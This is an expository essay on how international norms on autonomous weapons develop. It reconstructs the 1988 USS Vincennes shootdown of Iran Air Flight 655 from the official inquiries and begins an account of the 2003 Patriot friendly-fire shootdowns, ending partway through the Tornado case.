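# How international norms on autonomous weapons form, and the part played by incidents such as the USS Vincennes shootdown

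## What norms, autonomous weapons and precedents are

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States and campaigners have argued since about 2009 over how much control people must keep over such weapons. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under a United Nations treaty, but have so far not agreed on a binding rule. Both sides of the argument cite accidents with older, partly automated weapons, above all the 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes. Although these accidents are often cited, it is hard to tell whether any of them changed norms, meaning what states regard as acceptable in war.

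### Norms, treaties and custom

A norm is a shared understanding, among a group of actors, of what conduct is appropriate. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives a similar definition and emphasizes the sense of "ought", meaning that members of the group disapprove of anyone who breaks a norm, as they would not for a mere habit. Norms can be bad, as with those that supported slavery, which slaveholders and many people who owned no slaves thought proper. Some norms are only regional, and some have much weaker agreement than others.

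Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, counts legal norms as a sub-group of norms. Treaties set out written rules that bind only the states that have consented to them. For example, the first article of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits member states from using lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently, and from transferring them to anyone else. Because the ban covers only lasers designed to blind, it doesn't apply to a laser that measures distances and blinds a soldier by accident, although the second article obliges states to take feasible precautions against such accidents, including training.

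Customary law instead develops from what states do because they believe the law requires it. Lawyers look for evidence of both the conduct and the belief in military manuals, national legislation, court cases and official accounts of operations, according to *Customary IHL*, a guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) to the unwritten part of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. A customary rule binds every state, whichever treaties it has ratified, as the Asser Institute's *Customary IHL* notes. For example, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Biological Weapons (Rule 73)*, concluded that state practice had established the ban on using biological weapons as a customary rule, both in wars between states and in civil wars. If a navy keeps a sailor at the firing key as a matter of policy, because its admirals think this prudent, the practice counts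 towards customary law only if the navy also believes that the law requires it.

States may also share a norm that is not law. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The International Court of Justice (1996) acknowledged this consistent record when it considered the legality of nuclear weapons, but it did not declare a customary ban. It also found a continuing tension between an emerging belief that the law forbids such weapons and a strong attachment to deterrence. Non-use is therefore a plausible example of a norm without a matching rule of customary law, though fear of retaliation could also explain the restraint.

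That doubt raises the question of how to recognise a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink look at how states justify their actions. In the 1990s the United States explained why it felt compelled to go on using landmines in South Korea, and they argue that it would have had nothing to explain if there had been no norm against landmines. They separate the existence of a norm from obedience to it, because a researcher who infers a norm from behaviour cannot then use the norm to explain that behaviour.

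### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle of norms that begins when people with strong views about proper conduct, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped to found what became the Red Cross. His efforts led to the protection of medical staff and the wounded in war. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from and a way of describing the problem that makes an accepted practice look wrong. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress until they renamed the practice genital mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women, which tied it to human rights norms that already had wide support.

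A norm reaches a tipping point if enough states adopt it. In the evidence that Finnemore and Sikkink review, this rarely happens before a third of all states have done so. It also matters which states adopt the norm, since a ban on landmines achieves little without countries that make or use them. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third, supported such a ban. France and Britain, both producers, began supporting it in the middle of that year, and by December well over a hundred states had signed a treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody had yet explained why tipping occurs or how to predict it.

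Past that point the norm cascades. Governments adopt it even without pressure from their own citizens, because other states praise those that comply and censure those that do not, and because leaders want legitimacy, belonging and self-esteem. Women's suffrage shows how adoption speeds up. It took more than eighty years, until 1930, for twenty states to adopt it, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Eventually states take the norm for granted and stop debating it, though many norms never get that far. Few people now ask, for example, whether medics deserve protection in war.

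Accidents have no fixed place in this scheme. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that histories of particular norms emphasise chance occurrences and favourable events, and Solferino was one for Dunant. But they also insist that people build norms, so an event would matter mainly through the people who take it up. They also report Sikkink and Margaret Keck's claim that norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread especially well when a short chain of causes leads to the harm. Shooting down an airliner full of civilians causes that kind of harm, but the chain is longer when it includes a computer, a radar picture and a crew under pressure.

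Another idea is that norms also grow out of practice, the way armed forces routinely design, test, train with and use weapons. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) argue that these routines can settle what counts as appropriate without public debate. The two ideas can both be true, and *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* combines them.

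### Autonomous weapons and the loop

A weapon is autonomous if it attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a stored description of a target. The person who switches it on may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. This definition does not depend on what the weapon looks like or how sophisticated its software is, and an autonomous weapon need not use artificial intelligence. A drone whose pilot picks every target is not an autonomous weapon, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explained in November 2026.

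The Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships at close range, illustrates the difference between automation and autonomy. It entered service in the late 1970s. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) lists it among the weapons with fully automatic tracking and targeting that armed forces developed because human crews react too slowly to low-flying anti-ship missiles. In automatic mode, once the crew has switched the gun on, the radar detects an approaching object, the computer checks features such as its speed and course against preset limits, and the gun fires if the object is within them.

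This is automation under a British definition that Bode and Huelss quoted in 2018. The definition reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction" and can choose among courses of action. Systems that follow a known set of rules with predictable output counted as automated. The Phalanx in automatic mode does, however, meet the definition the US Department of Defense used at that time, which called a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it could select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

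A ban that used the British wording would cover few if any weapons in service, whereas one that used the American wording could cover guns that navies have relied on for decades. Bode and Huelss suggested that the British wording arguably excluded the near-term problem by definition. Like the American wording, the Red Cross definition is broad, covering weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The British emphasis on predictability also has a weakness, because a crew may know exactly which speeds and courses will make a gun fire without knowing that the next object to meet those criteria will be a friendly aircraft.

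Writers on control describe the steps from finding a target to attacking it as a loop. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until that person acts. A person is on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are out of the loop if they have no part in the attack after the weapon is activated. Many weapons have several modes, so an operator can switch the same weapon between these arrangements.

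The terms are useful but crude. Bode and Huelss report the objection that people also make decisions earlier, when they program the weapon. They also describe a finer scale by Noel Sharkey, which has five levels. At the highest level of human control, a person deliberates over a specific target before starting an attack. Lower on the scale, a person picks from a program's list of targets, and lower still, a person has limited time to veto the program's choice. Even a sailor in the loop may have only seconds to decide, and may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. These problems have led to demands for "meaningful human control", a proposed standard under which people must have enough understanding, time and power to decide on or stop an attack. Its exact content is still disputed.

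### The CCW and its consensus rule

States discuss autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which deals with weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Doswald-Beck explains in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that the convention itself holds the technical provisions, such as those on entry into force and amendment, while annexed protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. States adopted three protocols in 1980 and could add more as new weapons appeared, as they did in 1995 to ban blinding lasers. A binding CCW rule on autonomous weapons would probably also be a protocol. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to the treaty's member states, has worked on the subject since 2017.

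The CCW decides by consensus, so a single member state can block a proposal that nearly all the others support. More than 95 countries supported a treaty at the review conference that closed in Geneva on 21 November 2026, according to a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, reported by Anews. The conference agreed on two more years of expert work and left open whether the result would be binding.

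This rule makes it hard to apply the life cycle model to the Geneva talks. A norm might reach its tipping point with support from half the world's states and still produce no protocol, so the lack of a protocol is weak evidence that no norm exists. A text adopted by consensus also does not prove that governments share an understanding, because they can all accept a sentence that each reads differently.

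### Incidents as precedents

In arguments between states, a precedent is a past case that someone uses to justify or criticise present conduct. It need not involve a court and is not binding.

An incident can serve as evidence of what goes wrong. Bode, for example, links the demands that air defence systems (the radars, computers and weapons that detect, identify and shoot down aircraft and missiles) place on their operators to the loss of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and to two cases of friendly fire, mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces, in Iraq in 2003. Such a claim depends on facts that investigators can often establish, such as what the screens displayed and what the crew did. Even when the fault is clear, people can cite the same accident to support a ban, better training, or taking a fallible crew out of the loop.

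People also use incidents as analogies, arguing that a new case resembles an old one that others have already judged, and that it deserves the same verdict. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Richard Price's work to show that the association of chemical weapons with poison, which states had already prohibited, helped to sustain the ban on them. They add that such links are often not obvious and that advocates have to construct them. An opponent can therefore dispute the resemblance without disputing any fact of the old case, for instance by pointing out that a person aboard the USS Vincennes gave the order to fire.

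Conduct can itself become a precedent when others accept and repeat it, even if nobody draws a lesson from it or speaks publicly about it. Suppose an army lets a weapon attack without a human decision, and other governments learn of this but don't protest. Some of them may later do the same and see no need to explain themselves. Each repetition makes the conduct look more normal, so the precedent may encourage it instead of serving as a warning.

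Showing that an incident changed a norm requires evidence that a group of states changed what it treats as appropriate: governments start to excuse conduct they used to mention without apology, condemn conduct they used to ignore, or write a new limit into their manuals. Evidence must also link the incident to that change, ideally through papers from the time in which the people responsible give the incident as their reason. Rival explanations, such as new technology or a campaign already under way, must account for less of the change than the incident does. If a similar accident had no such effect, or if states that paid no attention to the incident changed their views at the same time, the incident explains less of the change. Citations alone are not enough, because people cite an accident because it is famous or because it suits a view they already held. Changes in equipment are not enough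 either, since a navy that redesigns a display after an accident may only have learned to do better what it already thought proper.

Silence is the hardest evidence to interpret. Governments that do not comment on an incident may accept the conduct, know too little about it, or not care. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the strongest norms also go without comment, because nobody thinks to question them. Before counting silence as acceptance, one would want to know that governments had the facts and an occasion to object, and that some of them later acted in the same way.

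## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Strait of Hormuz, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, reconstructed the events for the US military from witness testimony and the ship's data tapes. The tapes came from Aegis, the ship's computerised system for tracking targets and controlling weapons, which had recorded each contact's position, altitude and speed second by second. Much of the later argument about the incident starts from the mismatch between these recordings and what the crew remembered.

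### The fight with the gunboats

Iran and Iraq were at war, and both attacked merchant ships in the Gulf. American warships had escorted Kuwaiti tankers there since 1987. In May of that year, Iraq attacked the USS Stark by mistake. The Americans then revised their rules of engagement, the orders on when a captain may use force. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained in his endorsement of the report that captains no longer had to wait until someone shot at them. Shortly before 3 July, Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, which its air force shared with airliners, and American crews received warnings of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

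At 06:15 GMT (09:45 in Bandar Abbas), the crew of the Vincennes's helicopter reported fire from a group of small Iranian boats. Captain Will Rogers took the cruiser and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery towards them at high speed. At 06:39 he asked for permission to shoot. His superiors asked whether the boats were leaving, and his crew replied that they were approaching. Both ships opened fire at 06:43.

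The gun battle lasted twenty minutes, longer than the airliner's flight. At 06:50 a round jammed in one of the cruiser's two main guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles of the combat information center, where Rogers and his officers followed the battle on their screens.

Accounts differ on who was to blame for the battle. Crowe held that the Iranians had started it and that their actions were the "proximate cause" of the disaster. The crew said in radio calls that the ship was in international waters. But according to *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from ADST, an American association that collects diplomats' recollections, the cruiser was inside Iranian territorial waters, pursuing the boats. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, a paper for the Naval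 Postgraduate School, agrees and adds that there was no merchant ship to rescue, contrary to the first official reports.

### From take-off to launch

Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47, 27 minutes late. The cruiser's radar detected it at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" under an instruction that censors removed from the published report. The identification supervisor checked an airline timetable at his console, but no scheduled departure matched because the flight was late.

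He also had a device for querying transponders, the radios that answer a radar signal with a code. Civil and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, while only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code, 6760, from take-off until the missiles struck. But at about 06:50 the supervisor saw a Mode II code that intelligence reports had linked to Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit. A colleague then labelled the contact "F-14" on one of the large screens in front of the captain.

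Fogarty thought the Mode II code came from another aircraft. The supervisor had pointed his device at the airliner as it left the runway and then did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds. The device did not follow moving targets automatically, so it kept querying the area around the airfield after the airliner had flown on. Signals traveled unusually far in that morning's atmospheric conditions, and a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. Aegis, which matched transponder replies to tracks separately, never recorded a Mode II code for the airliner.

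The radio warnings began at 06:49. Fogarty counted five on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one. The last civil warning came from the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away. The civil warnings from the Vincennes addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft and gave its course and speed. Fogarty considered this wording ambiguous because a pilot could not be certain that the ship meant him. He also thought the crew of Flight 655, who were busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres, were probably not listening to the distress frequency.

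At 06:51 the officer who advised Rogers on air threats told the flagship that he had an approaching F-14 and meant to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. The admiral in command agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. His staff had no live data of their own to check the identification. At about the same time someone in the Vincennes's combat information center jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.

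The contact reached 20 miles at 06:52, and Rogers held his fire. The crew pointed a fire-control radar at it. A fighter pilot might have noticed the signal, but airliners do not normally carry a receiver for it, so the lack of a reaction proved nothing. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on data about contacts, began to report that it was descending. Crowe estimated that Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports.

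Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54. Two missiles hit the airliner seven minutes and eight seconds after the radar had first detected it. It was eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet and still in its assigned air corridor. Rogers had known of the contact as a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds. At 07:19 the ship reported that it had shot down an F-14.

### The work of Aegis and the work of the crew

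The following table divides the attack into its steps.

| Step | Aegis | People |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and tracking | Detected the aircraft, numbered its track and calculated its course, speed and altitude | Selected the track on a console to read these figures |
| Identification | Matched the Mode III code to the track | Labelled the aircraft as assumed enemy and then as an F-14 |
| Warning | None | Made the radio calls |
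| Assessment | Displayed the figures | Reported altitude and speed by voice, and advised the captain |
| Decision | None | Asked for the admiral's agreement and decided to fire |
| Launch | Fired the missiles once the crew had enabled them | Pressed the "firing authorize" button and turned the captain's key |

As the crew used it that morning, Aegis could not attack until a person acted, so it was not an autonomous weapon. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) notes that the system could also run at high levels of automation, from tracking to firing. One of the ship's two close-in guns was out of order, and the crew had put the other in automatic mode with a hold on firing. According to Crowe, nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another, which remained "a matter for human judgment".

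### Climbing or descending

Investigators could compare the tapes with testimony at several points in the flight. All the figures below come from Fogarty.

| Distance from the ship | Aegis data | What crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| About 12 miles | 12,000 feet and climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet and descending, 445 knots |
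| 10 miles (launch) | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | 10,000 feet and falling; 7,800 feet; 6,000 to 7,000 feet |
| 8 miles (impact) | 13,500 feet, 383 knots | 7,000 feet |

The recorded speed alone could not have shown whether the aircraft was an airliner or a fighter, because an Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400. Altitude was more informative, because an attacker might dive towards the ship while an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas would climb. The large screens that Rogers watched could not show altitude in real time. The altitude appeared on a small text display at each console, as a single number that did not indicate whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

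Suppose an operator selects the track at 16 miles and reads 11,230 feet. He can't tell from that number alone whether the aircraft is climbing, descending or flying level. To find out, he has to remember the number or write it down, wait, look again and subtract. At 14 miles the display reads 12,000 feet, so the aircraft has gained 770 feet over two miles. At about 380 knots, two miles take about 19 seconds, so the aircraft is climbing at roughly 2,400 feet a minute. But if he misremembers the first reading as 12,230 feet, he will conclude that the aircraft has lost 230 feet and is descending. He also has to be sure that both readings belong to the same aircraft, and he has to do all this during a gun battle.

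A simpler mistake is also possible. The coordinator was giving the range whenever there was a gap on the circuit, and Fogarty thought the coordinator might have swapped range and altitude, or that listeners might have confused the two. An aircraft that closed from 15 miles to 10 would then seem to descend from 15,000 feet to 10,000, or 1,000 feet per mile. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, gave the same rate of descent in his endorsement when describing the coordinator's reports. The coordinator remembered an altitude of 10,000 feet at 10 miles.

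The figure of 7,800 feet needs another explanation. Fogarty found that the airliner did pass through that altitude, but 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea. At least one crew member seems to have remembered a real altitude reading but placed it at the wrong time. One operator told investigators that he could not get the number out of his mind. However, this error cannot explain the reports before the launch that the aircraft was descending. Nobody can check the wording of those reports, because the ship did not record its internal voice circuits.

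### Explanations compared

Some proposed explanations concern why the crew thought the aircraft was descending. Others concern why Rogers fired, or why his ship was in such a position at all, so more than one may be true.

Fogarty suspected stress. Witnesses described the coordinator as shouting by the end. After consulting a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, Fogarty adopted the term "scenario fulfilment" for the way people who are convinced of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. The coordinator believed he was watching an F-14, so he perceived an attack. Recent experience would have encouraged this belief, since 125 of the 150 challenges that American ships in the Gulf had issued in the previous month went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

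Captain Rogers rejected this account of his crew. In a 1992 book quoted by Roberts, he cited the medical team's view that it was "highly implausible" for five or more people to misread their displays in the same way. But their matching memories may all have come from one mistaken report, because they shared a voice circuit on which one man was repeatedly announcing a descent. Crowe doubted that the others had reached their conclusion by themselves. They also gave their evidence days later, and had every reason to go over the event repeatedly in the meantime.

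The crew may instead have read real figures for the wrong aircraft. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships under track number 4474, while the Sides used 4131. Aegis then apparently changed the Vincennes's number for the airliner to 4131 automatically and without an alert. The old number went to an American naval aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who still typed 4474 would have seen figures for that aircraft. Dotterway developed this account in a master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), with help from Rogers, who had an interest in clearing his crew. Roberts and Dotterway explored it further in *The Vincennes Incident* (1995), using unclassified data from the official inquiry.

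Fogarty denied that this mix-up had occurred, because the data link never gave two aircraft the airliner's number. But one reading in his own timeline supports Dotterway. At 06:52 an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, and the data show an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, but the airliner never exceeded 385 in the timeline. The reports of a descent are harder to explain this way. Track 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after that reading, at about the time those reports began or earlier. The coordinator, who was their main source, also recalled that the number had changed when the aircraft was more than 30 miles away, so he probably knew the new one. Investigators could not recover which tracks Rogers and his adviser had selected.

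The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether Rogers would still have fired if he had known the correct altitude. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have attacked if he had relied on the system's data alone. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this one piece of information would have been decisive. The aircraft had come from a military airfield, was flying towards the ship and did not answer, and in Crowe's view Rogers would have had to treat any contact labelled "assumed hostile" as he would an F-14.

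If Crowe was right, the rules of engagement explain more of the outcome than the display does. Ding cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who called them "hair trigger" rules and a "permissive cause" of the disaster. The rules permitted Rogers to fire, but not every captain saw a threat. Two crew members on the Sides concluded that the aircraft was carrying pilgrims to Mecca. Their captain judged it harmless because of its path past his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and the absence of radar emissions. His decision was easier than Rogers's because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides and he was not fighting gunboats.

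According to Roberts's summary, a 1992 Newsweek investigation by John Barry and Roger Charles portrayed Rogers as an overeager captain and described a cover-up. Some naval officers and sailors told them that the Vincennes was a "Robo-cruiser" looking for trouble. Fogarty and both endorsing officers thought that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had. Their defence is more convincing for the last few minutes than for the pursuit, which left him so little attention for the air contact.

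Rogers had also rearranged his team on the voyage to the Gulf. He seated his most trusted air-defence officer beside him and gave that officer's usual post to a man who had not finished qualifying for it. Crist concluded that this removed a check on what the petty officers reported. The adviser could have read the altitude on the console in front of him but passed on the coordinator's reports instead. He told the investigators, "I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he had worked with and considered reliable.

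### The software and its developers

Ding, a political scientist, looks for causes long before the deployment. He theorises that military software becomes prone to accidents when its users have too little say in its development. American defence contractors traditionally followed a "waterfall" model, in which they fixed the requirements first, then designed, built, tested and delivered the system. Operators tried it only near the end, when changing the basic design was difficult and expensive. Confusing displays could therefore remain when the system entered service. Developers also had fewer chances to discover unforeseen hazards, and might not correct the faults that users did report.

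RCA had won the main Aegis contract in 1969. Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer there in the mid-1970s, had served on warships with earlier systems in Vietnam. He told Ding that he had argued fiercely for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but RCA did not include one. Jaffe also recalled that RCA would send the navy its written requirements and get one meeting of a few hours in return. He considered this far too little for designing how people and machines would work together.

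Ding has better contemporary evidence about testing. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, published a report on weapons tests three weeks after the shootdown. Its interviews were finished by March 1988, which limits the risk that hindsight influenced the auditors. They found that threats in the Aegis tests came only from a predictable area, and that other aircraft left just before a test attack began, so crews could guess what was coming.

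This supports Ding's general point that the navy had not learned how crews would cope with Aegis in a confused situation, but it doesn't show that the missing indicator caused the shootdown. For that claim Ding relies largely on Jaffe, who was speaking in 2023 about disputes from half a century earlier and acknowledged that his managers had made some valid objections. They had argued that space on the display was limited, that more data might overload the operator, and that the radar's beam was too broad vertically to measure changes in altitude accurately. His supervisor also said that the navy had never asked for the indicator. The navy did comment on the design, but through senior officers who had no operational experience of such systems. This suggests that it matters which users the developers consult.

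Ding tests his theory against two older ones. According to normal accident theory, disasters are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, where one failure quickly sets off another. The reassigned track number looks like the kind of freak interaction this theory predicts. Ding replies that such renumbering was a known risk and the software should have alerted the operator. Theorists of high reliability organisations argue that experienced crews and a safety culture can prevent accidents even with dangerous technology. Some evidence supports this view, since the officer in charge of tactics was reportedly uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes. But Ding doubts that even an excellent crew would have coped well with that much data in combat.

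Ding's theory is most convincing in explaining why the display was poor. It is less useful for explaining the decision to fire, because the crew member advising the captain did not consult his display and because Crowe may be right that the altitude made no difference. There is also little record of other crews to compare, since this was one of the first times the navy had used Aegis in battle. Ding applies the same theory to the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003.

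### Three lessons from the same facts

The radar data were accurate and the crew misreported them, but accurate altitude data would not have identified the aircraft. It was sending a code that military aircraft could also use, and Iranian fighters had been seen flying along civil air routes. An automatic system programmed to fire on any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings could have shot down the airliner without misreading anything. This weakens the argument that crews should trust the machine more because the errors were human. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described the leaked findings in those terms, and Fogarty gave the argument official support when he wrote that Rogers might not have attacked if he had relied solely on the system.

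One can equally conclude from the case that a human at the controls is not a safeguard by itself. The attack went ahead even though a trained crew had correct figures in front of them, one person raised the possibility of an airliner, a captain had to turn a key, and an admiral had to agree. Rogers had the power to hold his fire, and used it at 20 miles, but he lacked the other two things that meaningful human control is supposed to require, which are enough time and an accurate picture of the situation. The admiral was in a still weaker position. Fogarty found that the admiral agreed partly because he had confidence in Aegis, although he was acting on a voice report that contradicted the Aegis data. This resembles automation bias, except that he was misled by the system's reputation rather than its output. People who accept this lesson can still disagree about whether to give the crew more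 time and better information or to remove the crew from the decision.

A designer would instead blame the display for making officers subtract altitudes in their heads during a battle. An arrow pointing up or down would have shown at once that the coordinator was wrong. Crowe came close to this view when he visited a mock-up of the Aegis control room. He recommended putting vital data on the large screens, so that officers would not have to shift their attention between displays, and examining a way to mark contacts as "ascending" or "descending". Such a marking would have corrected the altitude error, but the contact would still have been labelled "F-14" on the screen.

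The facts of the case cannot show which lesson is best, because each depends on a guess about what would have happened with a different crew, machine or display.

### Inquiries, hearings and the settlement

The first official account contained several errors that favoured the navy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe said the aircraft was flying at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its usual air corridor, and diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. Fogarty found that it was slower, inside the corridor and climbing.

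Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defense, approved the investigation's findings on 19 August 1988. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for failing to check his information, but Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation. No one else faced discipline. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci promised changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for their operators. In a statement the same day (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House attributed the accident ultimately to the Iran-Iraq War.

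Congress then held hearings. Fogarty testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 8 September. According to Roberts, five psychologists testified before a House panel on 6 October on behalf of the American Psychological Association. They blamed "predictable failings" of human judgement under intense stress, made worse by complex technology. One of them, Richard Pew, asked for better methods of fitting the operator into a weapon's design from the start, because developers decide what to automate when they define its basic architecture. His testimony came closest to a proposal about automation, but it addressed how to design such systems well and suggested no limit on what they might do.

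The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, also investigated. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* says the agency found that the warnings had gone out on the wrong frequency. That is hard to reconcile with Fogarty's record of four calls on the civil distress frequency, since the crew of a British warship, HMS Beaver, gave him recordings they had made of the Vincennes's warnings on that frequency. The claim would be right for the five calls on the military frequency, at least three of which were addressed to an Iranian fighter or F-14 that did not exist.

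Iran accused the United States of violating international law and took its case to the International Court of Justice. doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, says that the two governments settled in 1996, and that President Reagan had earlier expressed deep regret in a diplomatic note but made no formal apology. The Black Vault, a website that republishes declassified documents, reports that under the settlement the United States voluntarily paid the victims' families 61.8 million dollars, about 213,000 dollars for each person killed, without admitting liability. Because the parties settled, the court never ruled on whether the attack was lawful or on what a crew must verify before it fires on the basis of computer data.

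Fogarty also proposed no rule on automation. Besides the changes to the displays, he wanted to add automation by having the transponder device follow a selected aircraft automatically. He recommended exercises in which crews had to pick out airliners from attackers, a study of stress, clearer radio warnings and safer air routes over the Gulf. Crist rejected the new wording for the warnings because he thought the existing revision was adequate. Fogarty advised leaving the rules of engagement unchanged. The navy treated the shootdown as a reason to improve its equipment and training, and neither its inquiry nor the reported terms of the settlement set any limit on what a weapon may do without a person.

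## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that was tracking him. In one shootdown, the Patriot's computers classified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile. In the other, they displayed a missile that probably did not exist. Both times, the soldiers accepted what their screens showed. The error on the USS Vincennes in 1988 was the crew's, because they misreported the airliner's altitude, which the computer had recorded correctly.

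### How a Patriot battery selects its targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of missile launchers and a control station for the crew. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the computer starts a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. It compares the flight path with stored criteria to classify the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal and so threatens the battery itself. The computer or the crew also uses the object's speed, position, electronic emissions and reply to a query to identify it as friendly, unknown or hostile.

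This query is called identification friend or foe (IFF) and works like the transponder check on the Vincennes. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted code, Mode 4. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder won't reply either, and a battery without the right codes will get no valid reply from any aircraft.

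The crew can run the battery in two modes, according to *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), who has more than 35 years of experience with such systems, much of it as an army psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats, but an operator "in the loop" must authorise any launch. In automatic mode, the battery fires at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator "on the loop" stops it. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

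The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle once someone had given it permission to start. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a weapon meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, but unsuitable for Patriot, which works at lower altitudes, where tracks are more crowded and ambiguous. When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for an operator to handle each step. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but the army came out of the war confident in the system. By 2002 its official guidance had made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*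 (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

### The British Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the air force's inquiry into the shootdown of the second aircraft, which had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their self-defence rules allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

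The board of inquiry traced the misclassification to the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available around the world, and an aircraft descending towards the base fitted them. The computer was working as intended, but the board thought the programmers should have set much tighter criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

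A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the misclassification. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's transponder before the engines started and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. The board suspected that the transponder's power supply had failed, a fault that the cockpit warning did not always show. The Patriot crew could not check Mode 1 because their battery did not have the codes, which the board counted as a contributory factor. But if the transponder had lost power, it may not have been able to answer in Mode 1 either.

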